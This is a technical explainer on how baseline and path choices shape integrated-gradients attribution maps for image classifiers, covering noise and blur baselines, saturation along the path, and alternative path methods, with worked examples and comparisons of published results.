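In the noise part of their ImageNet-C test, Choi and colleagues add Gaussian noise or shot noise, the grain of photographs taken in poor light, to the input. Integrated gradients with a noise baseline then gives very different scores to adjacent pixels of the same object. This result is also judged by eye. If the baseline is the image plus fresh noise ε, the input minus the baseline is −ε with or without extra grain in the photograph, so any additional speckle in the scores must come from the gradients.

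Gradients are noisy even on clean photographs. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) describes FORGrad, a method that reduces noise in attribution maps by smoothing high-frequency artefacts out of the gradient. These artefacts come mainly from two operations that shrink the picture inside the network: max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, and striding, which skips positions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* attributes speckle partly to the straight path, which brings in fine detail from the start. A speckled map is therefore not enough to show that a noise baseline caused the speckle.

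The 2017 paper's view that noise represents absence may not hold for a network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers on images made entirely of various replacement values, including noise, and the classifiers made confident class predictions for most of them.

A noise baseline can also keep a property that the model uses. In a study of depression detection from brain-wave recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, with the stated aim of preserving the recordings' general statistics while disrupting their patterns in time. This works if the network relies on those patterns. If it relied on the overall strength of the signal instead, the noise would have about the same strength as the recordings, and the scores would add up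 to roughly zero, as they did for the brightness model.

### What averaging over draws changes

The usual way to reduce speckle is to average the maps from many random baselines. With uniform noise, averaging k draws divides the standard deviation of the difference factor by √k, from 0.29 for one draw to 0.14 for four and 0.013 for 500, the number Sturmfels and colleagues used. The pixels that one draw hides also reappear in others.

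For a linear model, though, the average attribution over random baselines converges to wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), where wᵢ is the pixel's coefficient. Averaging the attributions from black and white baselines gives the same mid-grey map. Averaging over random baselines removes the randomness of the draws but keeps the assumption behind their distribution.

When Gaussian noise is centred on the image, each draw in a linear model gives pixel i the score −wᵢεᵢ, where wᵢ is the pixel's coefficient and εᵢ is the noise added to it. Because the noise averages to zero, the average score tends to zero for every pixel, whatever its coefficient. With F(x) = x², the average is −σ² for every x, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More generally, the average score depends on how the output curves as the pixel changes, and a constant slope adds nothing. Sturmfels and colleagues restrict the noise to the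 valid pixel range, which changes this result for wide noise. Their Gaussian baseline approaches the uniform one as σ grows.

They connect this baseline with SmoothGrad, a method from 2017 that adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results. One version multiplies each gradient by the noisy image. For a single draw, the two calculations are:

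- SmoothGrad times input: (xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂F(x + ε)/∂xᵢ
- Gaussian baseline: −εᵢ × ∂F(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ, with α drawn at random between 0 and 1

SmoothGrad and the Gaussian baseline both average gradients at noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad takes them only at the full noise level, while the Gaussian baseline takes them at every level along the path and uses a different multiplier. The published formula for the Gaussian baseline omits the minus sign, which reverses every score but doesn't change a map of absolute values. In a linear model, SmoothGrad times input averages to wᵢxᵢ and the Gaussian baseline averages to zero, so the methods aren't interchangeable despite their similar formulas.

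Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's maps look smooth because independent noise reduces the correlation between neighbouring pixels. In a normal photograph, neighbours have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. When each pixel has its own noise, the network has to use all of them. If this is right, the smoothness comes partly from assuming that pixels are independent, which is false for real photographs, and the map may give credit to pixels that the network ignores in the original image.

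Plain SmoothGrad has another limitation because it lacks a difference factor. A gradient measures the effect of brightening a pixel, which doesn't show whether the pixel's current value supports the class. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, using the gap between an insertion and a deletion test. With pixels ranked by the absolute size of their scores, SmoothGrad got 0.165 and integrated gradients got 0.080. With only positive scores ranked, which should mark the pixels that support the class, SmoothGrad fell to 0.020, while integrated gradients fell only to 0.076.

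### Making blur the path

With a blurred baseline, integrated gradients still follows a straight line, mixing the blurred and sharp images in changing proportions. Blur Integrated Gradients, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the blurring itself as the path. It starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually reduces the blur until it reaches the original. Let L(t) be the image after a Gaussian blur with variance t = σ², and T the largest variance. The score of pixel i is

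BlurIGᵢ = ∫ ∂F(L(t))/∂Lᵢ × dLᵢ/dt dt, from t = T to t = 0

The rate dLᵢ/dt replaces the constant difference factor. Blurring follows the heat equation, so this rate equals half the Laplacian of the blurred image, which measures how much a pixel differs from its immediate surroundings. At each level of blur, the Laplacian picks out edges about as wide as the blur.

Blur Integrated Gradients can show the scale of the detail a network relies on. For a photograph of a Maltese dog, most of the attribution accumulates as the blur decreases from σ = 3 to σ = 0, where fine detail returns. For a steel arch bridge, it accumulates between σ = 6 and σ = 3. For a container that the network classifies as "eggnog", Blur Integrated Gradients highlights the packaging label, while integrated gradients with random noise highlights the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified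 similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports the blur-based map.

"Attribution in Scale and Space" justifies gradually blurring the image with a rule from scale-space theory, the study of images at different levels of detail: moving away from the image should never create or strengthen a local bright or dark spot. Gaussian blurring is the only filter that satisfies this rule along with conditions of symmetry, continuity and equal treatment of all scales. Fading to black makes some dark spots darker, and mixing in noise creates new spots, which the paper gives as the cause of false features in an attribution map of a starfish.

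The guarantee concerns spots in the picture, however, and a network can still recognise something new in a blurred image. For lemons, the most common wrong label just before the path reaches "lemon" is "ping-pong ball". Xu and colleagues consider this confusion natural because the two have similar shapes. Using 50 images from each of 100 classes, they also measured how far such labels were from the correct ones in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for the blur path and 9.17 for a random baseline, a modest improvement that only just passed their significance test.

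"Attribution in Scale and Space" presents the method as removing the need to choose a baseline, but the path still needs a starting image. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so the integral reduces to wᵢ times the difference between the pixel's original value and its value in the most blurred image. Ordinary integrated gradients gives the same score with that blurred image as the baseline. With unlimited blur, the path for the row (0, 0, 1, 1) starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the brightness model's scores are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which still total zero.

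In a nonlinear network, the path affects the scores. A pixel whose value matches the starting colour may still receive a score, because its value can change and return as the blur changes. The method also works better on blurred photographs. Blurring a Gaussian-blurred photograph further produces the same images as continuing to blur the sharp one, so its path is the remaining part of the original path. A large enough T leaves plenty of change to attribute.

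The user must choose T and the number of steps, and both affect which scales the calculation covers well. Xu and colleagues say that T should be large enough to leave no information in the most blurred image. Their formula takes equal steps in the variance, so with 50 steps and a maximum σ of 50, the first step from the sharp image would go from σ = 0 to σ ≈ 7. All the evidence for the Maltese dog appeared within that range. Equal steps in σ would cover it one pixel at a time.

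Xu and colleagues also acknowledge a bias towards shape. On a photograph of a baboon, their method removes detail and so emphasises the outline of the head and limbs. Integrated gradients with a greyscale copy as the baseline removes colour instead, so it picks out the pink face.

Comparisons with ordinary integrated gradients are mixed. On the object-location test of Kapishnikov and colleagues, a black baseline scores 0.710. Xu and colleagues report 0.738 for the blur path and 0.709 for four averaged random baselines. On 141 retinal photographs, the blur path scored highest on the same test (0.831 against 0.828 for black), but the random baselines had a clearly better F1 score (0.344 against 0.293), which balances missed pixels against false alarms.

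*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared the blur path with a black baseline on six networks. On each of three tests of fidelity to the model, the blur path scored better on three networks and worse on the other three. The repeated blurring also made each step require considerably more computation.

Murphy and Shrestha found a large advantage for the blur path on ResNet-50, 0.199 against 0.080, when they ranked pixels by absolute score. They restored and removed pixels using a blurred copy of the image, which may favour a method built on blur. They also checked whether the signed scores of a random group of pixels predicted how much the logit changed when that group was removed. The correlation was 0.003 for the blur path, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.020 for ordinary integrated gradients.

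## Why does saturation still affect the map after integrating from a baseline?

Besides hiding colours or textures, a baseline determines the points at which gradients are computed. Integrated gradients was meant to avoid relying only on gradients from the flat region around the image, but it gives equal weight to every point on the straight line from the baseline to the image, and most of that line may be flat too. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) gives the example of a grey image that gradually turns into a photograph of a harvester. The logit for "harvester" rises mostly over the first third of the path and then stays nearly constant. The remaining two thirds mostly increase the contrast, but they supply two thirds of the gradients in the average.

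This can distort the map because a network with many inputs, unlike the one-input network from 2017, does not always have small gradients where its output is flat.

### Large gradients that cancel

The slope of the output along the path, g′(α), is the sum of every pixel's contribution, which is its difference factor times its gradient. With one input that differs from its baseline value, a slope of zero means a gradient of zero. With several, the slope is also zero when large positive and negative contributions cancel. Consider

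F(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 3 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − 3 × ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

with the baseline (0, 0) and the image (1, 1). Both pixels equal α everywhere on the path, so the two ReLU terms cancel and the output is min(2α, 1). It reaches 1 halfway and then stays flat.

Over the first half of the path, both gradients are 1, which gives each pixel 0.5. Over the second half, where the output is flat, the gradients are +3 and −3, which adds 1.5 to the first pixel's score and subtracts 1.5 from the second's. The final scores are 2 and −1, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. But the two pixels contributed equally to the rise in the output, and the flat half has given them scores of opposite sign. Using more steps wouldn't help, because these are the exact values of the integral.

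The late gradients are correct. Lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.5 in the finished image raises the output from 1 to 2.5, so the model does respond to that pixel. But the straight path changes both pixels together, so the scores mix what produced the rise from the baseline with how the model would respond to changes the path doesn't make.

Contributions can cancel far more in a photograph. Suppose all 150,528 pixel values make contributions of the same size s, with random signs. The absolute contributions add up to 150,528s, but the signed sum is typically only about √150,528 × s, or 388s. The output can therefore look almost flat while the map receives a lot of positive and negative attribution.

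Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) that, in real networks, the overall size of the gradient was about ten times that of its component along the path. In one example with a black baseline, the output's slope along the path was close to zero from α = 0.3 onwards, but the gradients stayed large. The gradients also did not reliably average out, because they tended to be similar at different points on the path.

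### How much of the map comes from the flat part?

Miglani and colleagues measured the effect on 2,500 ImageNet validation images, using three convolutional networks. They attributed the logit of the labelled class using 200 steps and a baseline of zeros, which they describe as grey in their harvester figure. For each image, they found the first point at which the logit had completed 90 per cent of its rise, then computed the attribution separately before and after that point.

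The table gives averages. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, so it measures the size of a map regardless of sign. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when their patterns are unrelated.

| Measure | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the 90% point (α) | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| L2 norm, late part ÷ early part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
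| Cosine similarity, early and late | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, early and full map | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, late and full map | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the late scores add up to only a ninth of the early total, yet the late part of the map is about twice as large as the early part. The two parts have rather different patterns, and the full map resembles the late part more. Measuring size by adding up absolute scores instead of squares gives similar ratios (2.54, 1.82 and 1.82).

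Miglani and colleagues attribute the late part's larger contribution to its length, since the individual gradients there are smaller. This explanation fits Inception-v3, where the late part covers 72 per cent of the path on average. It is less convincing for VGG-19, where the two parts are almost equally long on average but the late part's contribution is still 1.73 times as large. Late gradients may be more consistent from step to step and so add up to more, but averages over many images aren't enough to confirm this.

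A stricter definition of "flat" weakens the effect. If the flat part starts only after 99 per cent of the rise, the ratios of late to early attribution fall to 1.57, 1.05 and 0.76, so the late part no longer contributes most of the attribution for VGG-19. Even there, the last quarter of the path contributes about three quarters as much as everything before it. The late part is also not always flat, because the logit can overshoot its final value and come back down.

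Miglani and colleagues scored the early, late and full maps separately to test whether the late gradients make the map worse. Their faithfulness test deletes pixels in steps of 10 per cent, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and measures the area between the two output curves. A higher score is better, and zero means the ranking carries no information. The sensitivity test adds random noise of up to 0.05 to the normalised image ten times and records the largest relative change in the map, so a lower score is better.

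| Network | Faithfulness: early | Late | Full | Sensitivity: early | Late | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.571 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.771 | 0.915 | 0.807 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.597 | 0.896 | 0.712 |

The early map is the most faithful in every comparison, but its faithfulness is only 11 to 17 per cent higher than that of the full map. The late map still scores more than half as much as the early one, so it contains some signal.

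The faithfulness test deletes pixels by setting them to zero, which is also the baseline value. Deleting a pixel that is already zero changes nothing, so the test can't reveal pixels that the baseline hides. The test may also favour the early gradients, which come from images closer to the all-zero input.

### Logits and probabilities saturate differently

These measurements use the logit. Explaining the class probability p instead changes the weight of each point on the path, because the gradient of the probability contains the term

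p × (1 − p) × (gradient of the class's own logit)

along with terms for the rival logits. The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the network becomes nearly certain of the class, softmax therefore suppresses the gradients over the rest of the path, including those that would have cancelled.

Softmax does little to reduce the effect of saturation when the network stays unsure. The probability of "fireboat" in TensorFlow's example levels off at about 40 per cent, where softmax's multiplier is 0.24, almost its maximum. Near the baseline, a class with a probability of 0.001 has a multiplier of about 0.001, so an early rise in its logit adds little to the map. Softmax therefore increases the share of the map that comes from the plateau in such cases. Miglani and colleagues warn that softmax can either mute or amplify the saturated gradients.

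It helps to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the path before relying on a map. If the output is flat where the gradients are large, comparing the full map with one integrated only over the path before the plateau shows how much the plateau changes the result.

### Cutting, bending and reweighting the path

Miglani and colleagues propose Split Integrated Gradients, which keeps the early map and discards the rest. Its scores add up to 90 per cent of the output difference. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a detail that starts to affect the output only at high contrast can lose most of its credit.

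The rule also relies on the output rising from the baseline to the input. In the earlier example, the output is 0.82 for the blurred baseline and 0.80 for the photograph, which puts the 90 per cent mark at 0.802. The baseline's output is already above that mark, so the split comes at α = 0 and the map is blank.

Guided Integrated Gradients keeps both endpoints but bends the path between them. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients towards the image, typically the lowest 10 per cent of those that haven't reached their final values. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have shrunk. Completeness still holds, because it holds for any path between the two endpoints.

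The path can stray far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested a version with anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. They scored how well the maps located objects in ImageNet photographs and signs of disease in retinal photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tried three choices of baseline and averaged the maps when a choice included more than one baseline.

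| Images and method | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet: guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| ImageNet: guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Retina: integrated gradients | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retina: guided, no anchors | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retina: guided, 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

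The ImageNet figures come from an Inception network. A simple edge detector that doesn't use the network scored 0.610 on the same images. With a black baseline, the guided path beats that score by roughly twice as much as the straight path does. On retinal images, the guided path without anchors does much worse than the straight one and falls almost to chance with random baselines. These results don't support Kapishnikov and colleagues' conclusion that their method performs well whichever baseline the user picks, at least for the version without anchors. With 20 anchors, the guided path's advantage on retinal images nearly disappears when the baselines are random.

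Human annotations show where an object is but don't show which parts of the image the network uses. A separate test restores the highest-ranked regions and tracks the class probability. In that test, guided paths with 40 anchors did better than guided paths with none on every network tested. More anchors bring the path closer to the straight line, so the path that best located objects in photographs wasn't the one that best recovered the network's output.

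Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, keep the straight path but multiply each gradient by the slope of the output at that point:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ × g′(α) dα

Where the output is flat, g′(α) is zero, so the gradients receive no weight even if they are large. This removes the effect of the plateau without a cut-off. Walker and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images with black baselines. On ResNet-101, integrated gradients scored 0.498 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.181 for deletion, where lower is better. The split method scored 0.535 and 0.148, the guided method 0.547 and 0.155, and their own method 0.592 and 0.108.

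Part of this advantage comes from numerical accuracy. The output often changes within a short stretch where few evenly spaced steps fall, so Walker and colleagues first trace the output curve and concentrate their steps where it rises. In a separate comparison on ResNet-101, the weighting alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding the better-placed steps raised it to 0.586. Their deletion test also turns pixels black, the colour of the baseline, so it can't detect pixels that are already black.

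The weighting breaks completeness, because the scores add up to the integral of g′(α)² instead of g′(α). In the two-pixel model above, the slope is 2 over half the path, so the scores add up to 2 although the output rises by only 1. Walker and colleagues claim completeness for outputs that never fall, but their proof changes the variable of integration without adjusting the rate at which the pixels change. Losing completeness doesn't affect tests that only rank pixels, but it means a score is no longer a pixel's share of the change in output. The weighting can also give a pixel positive credit for pulling the output down, because the slope is negative wherever the output falls along the path.

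### A difference factor of zero

All three methods still assign zero attribution to a pixel that matches the baseline. The split and decision-based methods multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for that pixel. In the guided method, the pixel already has its final value, so it doesn't change along the path. With a black baseline, the black beetle therefore stays unmarked in all three.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, change the baseline as well as the path, using the model's gradients to construct both. Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, which Myana and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps the baseline and the path but drops the difference factor. At each step, it divides the change in output among the pixels according to the weights

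wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the credit concentrates on large gradients. The weights add up to 1 at every step, so the scores add up to the total change in output. On a plateau there is almost no change to divide, however large the gradients are.

The scores below compare the methods on the two-pixel model from this section and on the earlier contrast detector, F(x) = x₂ − x₁, with the image (0, 1). Both baselines are black.

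| Method | Model with cancelling gradients | Contrast detector |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Split, at 90% | 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0.9 |
| Guided | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Decision-based | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Entropy-regularized | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The guided method doesn't help with the cancelling gradients in the contrast detector. It moves both pixels together because their gradients are equal in absolute size. Only the entropy-regularized method gives the dark pixel any attribution.

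However, the new method also gives credit to pixels that the model ignores, because a gradient of zero still has a weight above zero (exp(0) is 1). If a third, unused pixel is added to the contrast detector and τ is set to 3, the recommended value, the two pixels that matter score 0.37 each and the unused one scores 0.26. Integrated gradients would always give the unused pixel zero. In practice, the ranking may matter more than the exact scores. On all three networks tested with FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images made of separate parts, the new method was better than integrated gradients at keeping ignored parts below the importance threshold.

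Myana and colleagues also provide evidence from newer networks, including vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Averaged over 100 ImageNet images, the output curve from a black baseline has a flat start, a rapid rise and a plateau. Split Integrated Gradients removes only the end of the curve, so it keeps the flat start. The curve confirms saturation in this more recent work, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary map comes from the flat parts.

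On the transformer ViT-Base, the entropy-regularized method had an insertion score of 0.693, compared with 0.535 for integrated gradients. An earlier method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, scored 0.692. Both methods divide each step's change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. They drop the difference factor as well as discounting flat stretches, so the improvement can't be credited to the discounting alone. However, on ResNet-101, integrated gradients did better than both on a test that restores pixels and tracks accuracy.

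The claimed gain in stability, about 47 times over the next-best method, needs similar caution. Two of the three stability measures use the absolute change in the map, which favours a method that spreads small scores over every pixel. The third divides the change by the size of the map, and by that measure the advantage on ImageNet ranges from 1.4 to 13 times. A completely uniform map would also be stable, and Myana and colleagues acknowledge that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

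Without the difference factor, the map still depends on the baseline, because the baseline determines the images at which the method takes its gradients. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with their method on two networks. Black, white and other constant colours gave similar average results for locating objects, with overlap scores between 0.121 and 0.132 on the transformer EVA-02. Gaussian noise lowered the EVA-02 score to 0.032 but barely changed the result on ResNet-101.

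## What does the model do on the images between the baseline and the input?

With 50 steps, integrated gradients runs the model once on the photograph and 49 times on altered copies of it. The baseline determines what those copies look like. The training data may have contained nothing like them, yet 98 per cent of the gradients in the average come from them.

### Faded, blended and noisy images

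Halfway along the straight path, every pixel takes the average of its values in the baseline and the photograph.

| Baseline | Image at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Black | The photograph at half brightness |
| Mean colour | The photograph at half contrast |
| Blurred copy | A soft photograph with its finest detail at half strength |
| Uniform noise | A faded photograph under faded noise |
| Another photograph | A double exposure |

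The images near the baseline are stranger. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the first of 50 steps from a black baseline gives a white pixel the value 5, and a person would see only a black rectangle.

Training adjusts a network to label photographs correctly, but it doesn't directly control the network's output or gradients on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training images. Where the path passes through such inputs, the gradients may therefore be by-products of training that play no role when the network classifies a photograph. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) warn in *FRInGe* that the straight path can cross regions where artefacts dominate the gradients. Sarpong and Commey list "off-manifold perturbations", meaning changes that produce implausible inputs, among the common failure modes of attribution methods.

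How much of a path is unfamiliar to the network depends on its training. If the training pipeline randomly darkened images to as little as 60 per cent of their brightness, for example, only the first three fifths of a path from black would be darker than anything in training.

### Baselines that the model classifies with confidence

The model can already favour a class at the baseline itself, as Picard and colleagues report for most of their replacement values. They gave a ResNet50V2 classifier eight images, each filled by a different replacement rule, and recorded its five most probable classes for each. In the appendix on this experiment, however, they claim high probabilities for only "some" of the images. The result shows that baselines can be far from neutral, but it is weak evidence of how often they are, since it comes from one network.

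The paper uses eleven replacement rules. Five fill the image with one colour: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour, or the image's own mean colour. Two use noise, and four shuffle the image's pixels or its frequency components. None uses blur, so these results don't show whether a blurred baseline is neutral.

Picard and colleagues argue that people chose these placeholders because they look empty to humans. But a network can treat a flat patch as evidence for a class, depending on the images it was trained on. It also has no output for "nothing here" unless its designers included such a class, because the softmax probabilities must add up to 1 even for a black rectangle.

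A confident baseline can still meet the 2017 paper's requirement of a near-zero score, which concerns only the class being explained. Suppose a model with two pixels and two classes has the logits

dog = 5x₁ and jellyfish = 5 − 5x₂

For the black baseline (0, 0), the probability of "dog" is 0.007 and that of "jellyfish" is 0.993. For the image (1, 1), these probabilities are reversed. If we explain the probability of "dog", integrated gradients attributes 0.493 to each pixel, although x₂ has no effect on the dog logit. The second pixel still gets credit because increasing x₂ removes the evidence for "jellyfish" in the black baseline.

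With the baseline (0, 1), both classes start at a probability of 0.5. The first pixel then receives all of the 0.493 rise, and the second receives none. Explaining the logit instead of the probability would also remove the second pixel's credit, even with the black baseline.

A stricter definition of neutrality takes all the classes into account. Picard and colleagues want a baseline's logits to be almost equal. Martino and Tschiatschek likewise define "no information" as a uniform prediction, which assigns a probability of 1/C to each of C classes, rather than as a particular image. With 1,000 classes, each probability would be 0.001, so a uniform prediction also nearly meets the older requirement.

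Even a uniform prediction doesn't mean that features are absent, because strong evidence for different classes can cancel out. Martino and Tschiatschek also allow other references, such as a tie between two chosen classes, when the user wants to explain a particular contrast.

### Should confidence rise along the path?

Moving from a baseline with no evidence for the class towards the photograph doesn't by itself guarantee that the model becomes more confident in that class. On the way to "lemon", for instance, the blur path passed through images that the network mislabelled, most often as "ping-pong ball". Choi and colleagues require that the class probability never fall along the path, reasoning that each step moves closer to the photograph.

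Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, argue that every intermediate image should lie between the absence and the presence of the features. Choi and colleagues cite them as having proved that paths from a black baseline violate this condition, but Akhtar and Jalwana call the problem "largely unexplored" and treat it as unknown whether existing paths satisfy the condition.

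Choi and colleagues measured how steadily class confidence rises along the path by computing its Spearman rank correlation with position on the path. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and around 0 if it has no overall trend.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Spread | Blur path | Guided path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | ±0.460 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
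| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.28 | ±0.615 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.76 | ±0.379 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | ±0.474 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | ±0.399 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Swin-T | 0.88 | ±0.326 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, confidence must have tended to fall on some EfficientNet paths, because correlations between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.28 can't have a standard deviation above 0.45. The Swin-T figures would fit a mixture in which 88 per cent of paths rise at every step and 12 per cent have no trend, so an average of 0.88 doesn't imply that a typical path is slightly uneven. Choi and colleagues don't say how many images the averages are based on, so it is hard to judge how precise they are.

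A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of each change, which matters because the output is often nearly flat over much of the path. For example, confidence might rise from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 over the first three of ten points and then fall by 0.001 at each remaining step, ending at 0.893. The correlation would be −0.02, although confidence rose by almost 0.8 overall. If confidence instead rose steadily from 0.800 to 0.809, the correlation would be 1.

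A perfect correlation doesn't rule out the distortions of a static baseline either. A linear model's output changes at a constant rate along any straight path. The contrast detector's output therefore rises steadily from a black baseline to the image (0, 1), which gives a correlation of 1, but the dark pixel it relies on still gets an attribution of zero.

Choi and colleagues' method reaches correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 on the six networks, but its baselines look almost exactly like the original photographs. Their average scores on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference for which 0 means identical, are between 0.014 and 0.025 when computed with a VGG network. Yet they cut the model's confidence by 70 to 95 per cent. An optimiser searched close to each photograph for an image with lower confidence, so a steady rise in confidence from the baseline to the photograph is largely a product of that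 search. It doesn't show that the visible features were missing from the baseline. The 2017 paper's altered microscope, which scored zero for "elephant", is a reason not to rely on a low score in this way.

The model's confidence can also fall for good reasons. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the dog's outline might be clear at low contrast and the cat's only at high contrast. The probability of "dog" would rise and then drop as the cat appeared, and the drop would correctly reflect the model's uncertainty about the full-contrast photograph. A failure of monotonicity is therefore more useful as a reason to inspect the intermediate images than as grounds for rejecting the path.

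Even when the output rises steadily along the path, individual pixels may not contribute consistently. Akhtar and Jalwana check each pixel separately, keeping a gradient from the path only if it has the same sign as the gradient at the photograph and a smaller magnitude. The magnitude rule is hard to reconcile with their argument, which associates the absence of a feature with steeper gradients.

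Choi and colleagues claim that if the model's output rises along the path, each pixel's gradient has the same sign at both ends. The two-pixel model with cancelling gradients is a counterexample. Its output never falls between the black baseline and the image, but the second pixel's gradient starts at +1 and ends at −3.

### Slopes on the path and slopes at the image

Even a path with steadily rising confidence can collect gradients that differ from those at the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, analyse this using the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region it computes

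F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

with fixed slopes w and a fixed offset b. They propose a property called weak dependence: within one region, an attribution map should depend only on that region's slopes and offset. Two images in the same region should therefore get the same map. The plain gradient meets this condition because it equals the slopes. Integrated gradients doesn't, because it averages the slopes of every region that the path crosses.

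Akhtar and Jalwana illustrate the conflict with a two-input function whose slopes are (1, 4) when both inputs are at most 1 and (4, 1) when both are greater than 1, but the scores they print for a baseline of (0, 0) are wrong. Their scores for the image (1.5, 1.5) are (3.5, 6.5), which add up to 10, although the output rises by only 8.5. Their scores for (4, 4) are (20, 19), which add up to 39 instead of 21. Their offsets also make the function jump from 6 to 7 as the path passes (1, 1), which gradients can't account for.

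The following corrected version keeps their slopes but has no jumps:

F(x) = x₁ + 3 × ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 4x₂ − 3 × ReLU(x₂ − 1)

The model's output is x₁ + 4x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 4x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. Two thirds of the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1.5, 1.5) lies in the first region. The average gradient for x₁ is therefore (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2, and x₁'s score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 4.5.

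| Image | Gradient at the image | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (4, 1) | (3, 4.5) | 7.5 |
| (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (5, 5) | 10 |
| (4, 4) | (4, 1) | (13, 7) | 20 |

At all three images, a small change in x₁ affects the output four times as much as the same change in x₂. Yet integrated gradients ranks x₂ higher at the first image, ties the two at the second, and ranks x₁ higher at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret's original example, which uses slopes of 3 instead of 4, shows the same reversal and satisfies completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret consider such rankings counter-intuitive.

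### Why weak dependence and completeness conflict

Weak dependence and completeness conflict for scores that simply add up. The images (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) are in the same region, so weak dependence requires their maps to be identical. But completeness requires the scores to add up to 7.5 for the first image and 20 for the second.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a more general result. They call a map complete if some fixed rule, not necessarily addition, can recover the change in output from the map, the image, the baseline and the baseline's own map. Even under this looser definition, no attribution map can in general satisfy both properties for piecewise-linear functions.

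The proof relies on a region with D inputs having D slopes and one offset, while a map has only D scores. Regions with different slopes or offsets must therefore sometimes share a map, and that map doesn't determine which output change the rule should return.

The function F(x) = x has a slope of 1 everywhere. A second function, G, rises with a slope of 1 up to x = 1, stays flat until x = 2, and then rises with a slope of 1 again. If the map is the slope, it is 1 for both functions at the baseline, x = 0, and at the image, x = 3. But F rises by 3 between those points and G rises by only 2, so no rule that uses only the maps at the baseline and the image can give the correct rise for both functions.

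The counting argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the slopes and the offset. Otherwise a method could encode the offset in distant decimal places of the scores, though no practical method does this.

One exception is a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added inside the network), where every region's offset is zero, so the slopes are enough to recover the output. The offset also cancels when the baseline and the image lie in the same region. Akhtar and Jalwana use nearby baselines for this reason, as do Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*. The scores still vary within the region, though. With the baseline (3, 3), they are (−6, −1.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 1) at (4, 4), so only their ratio stays the same.

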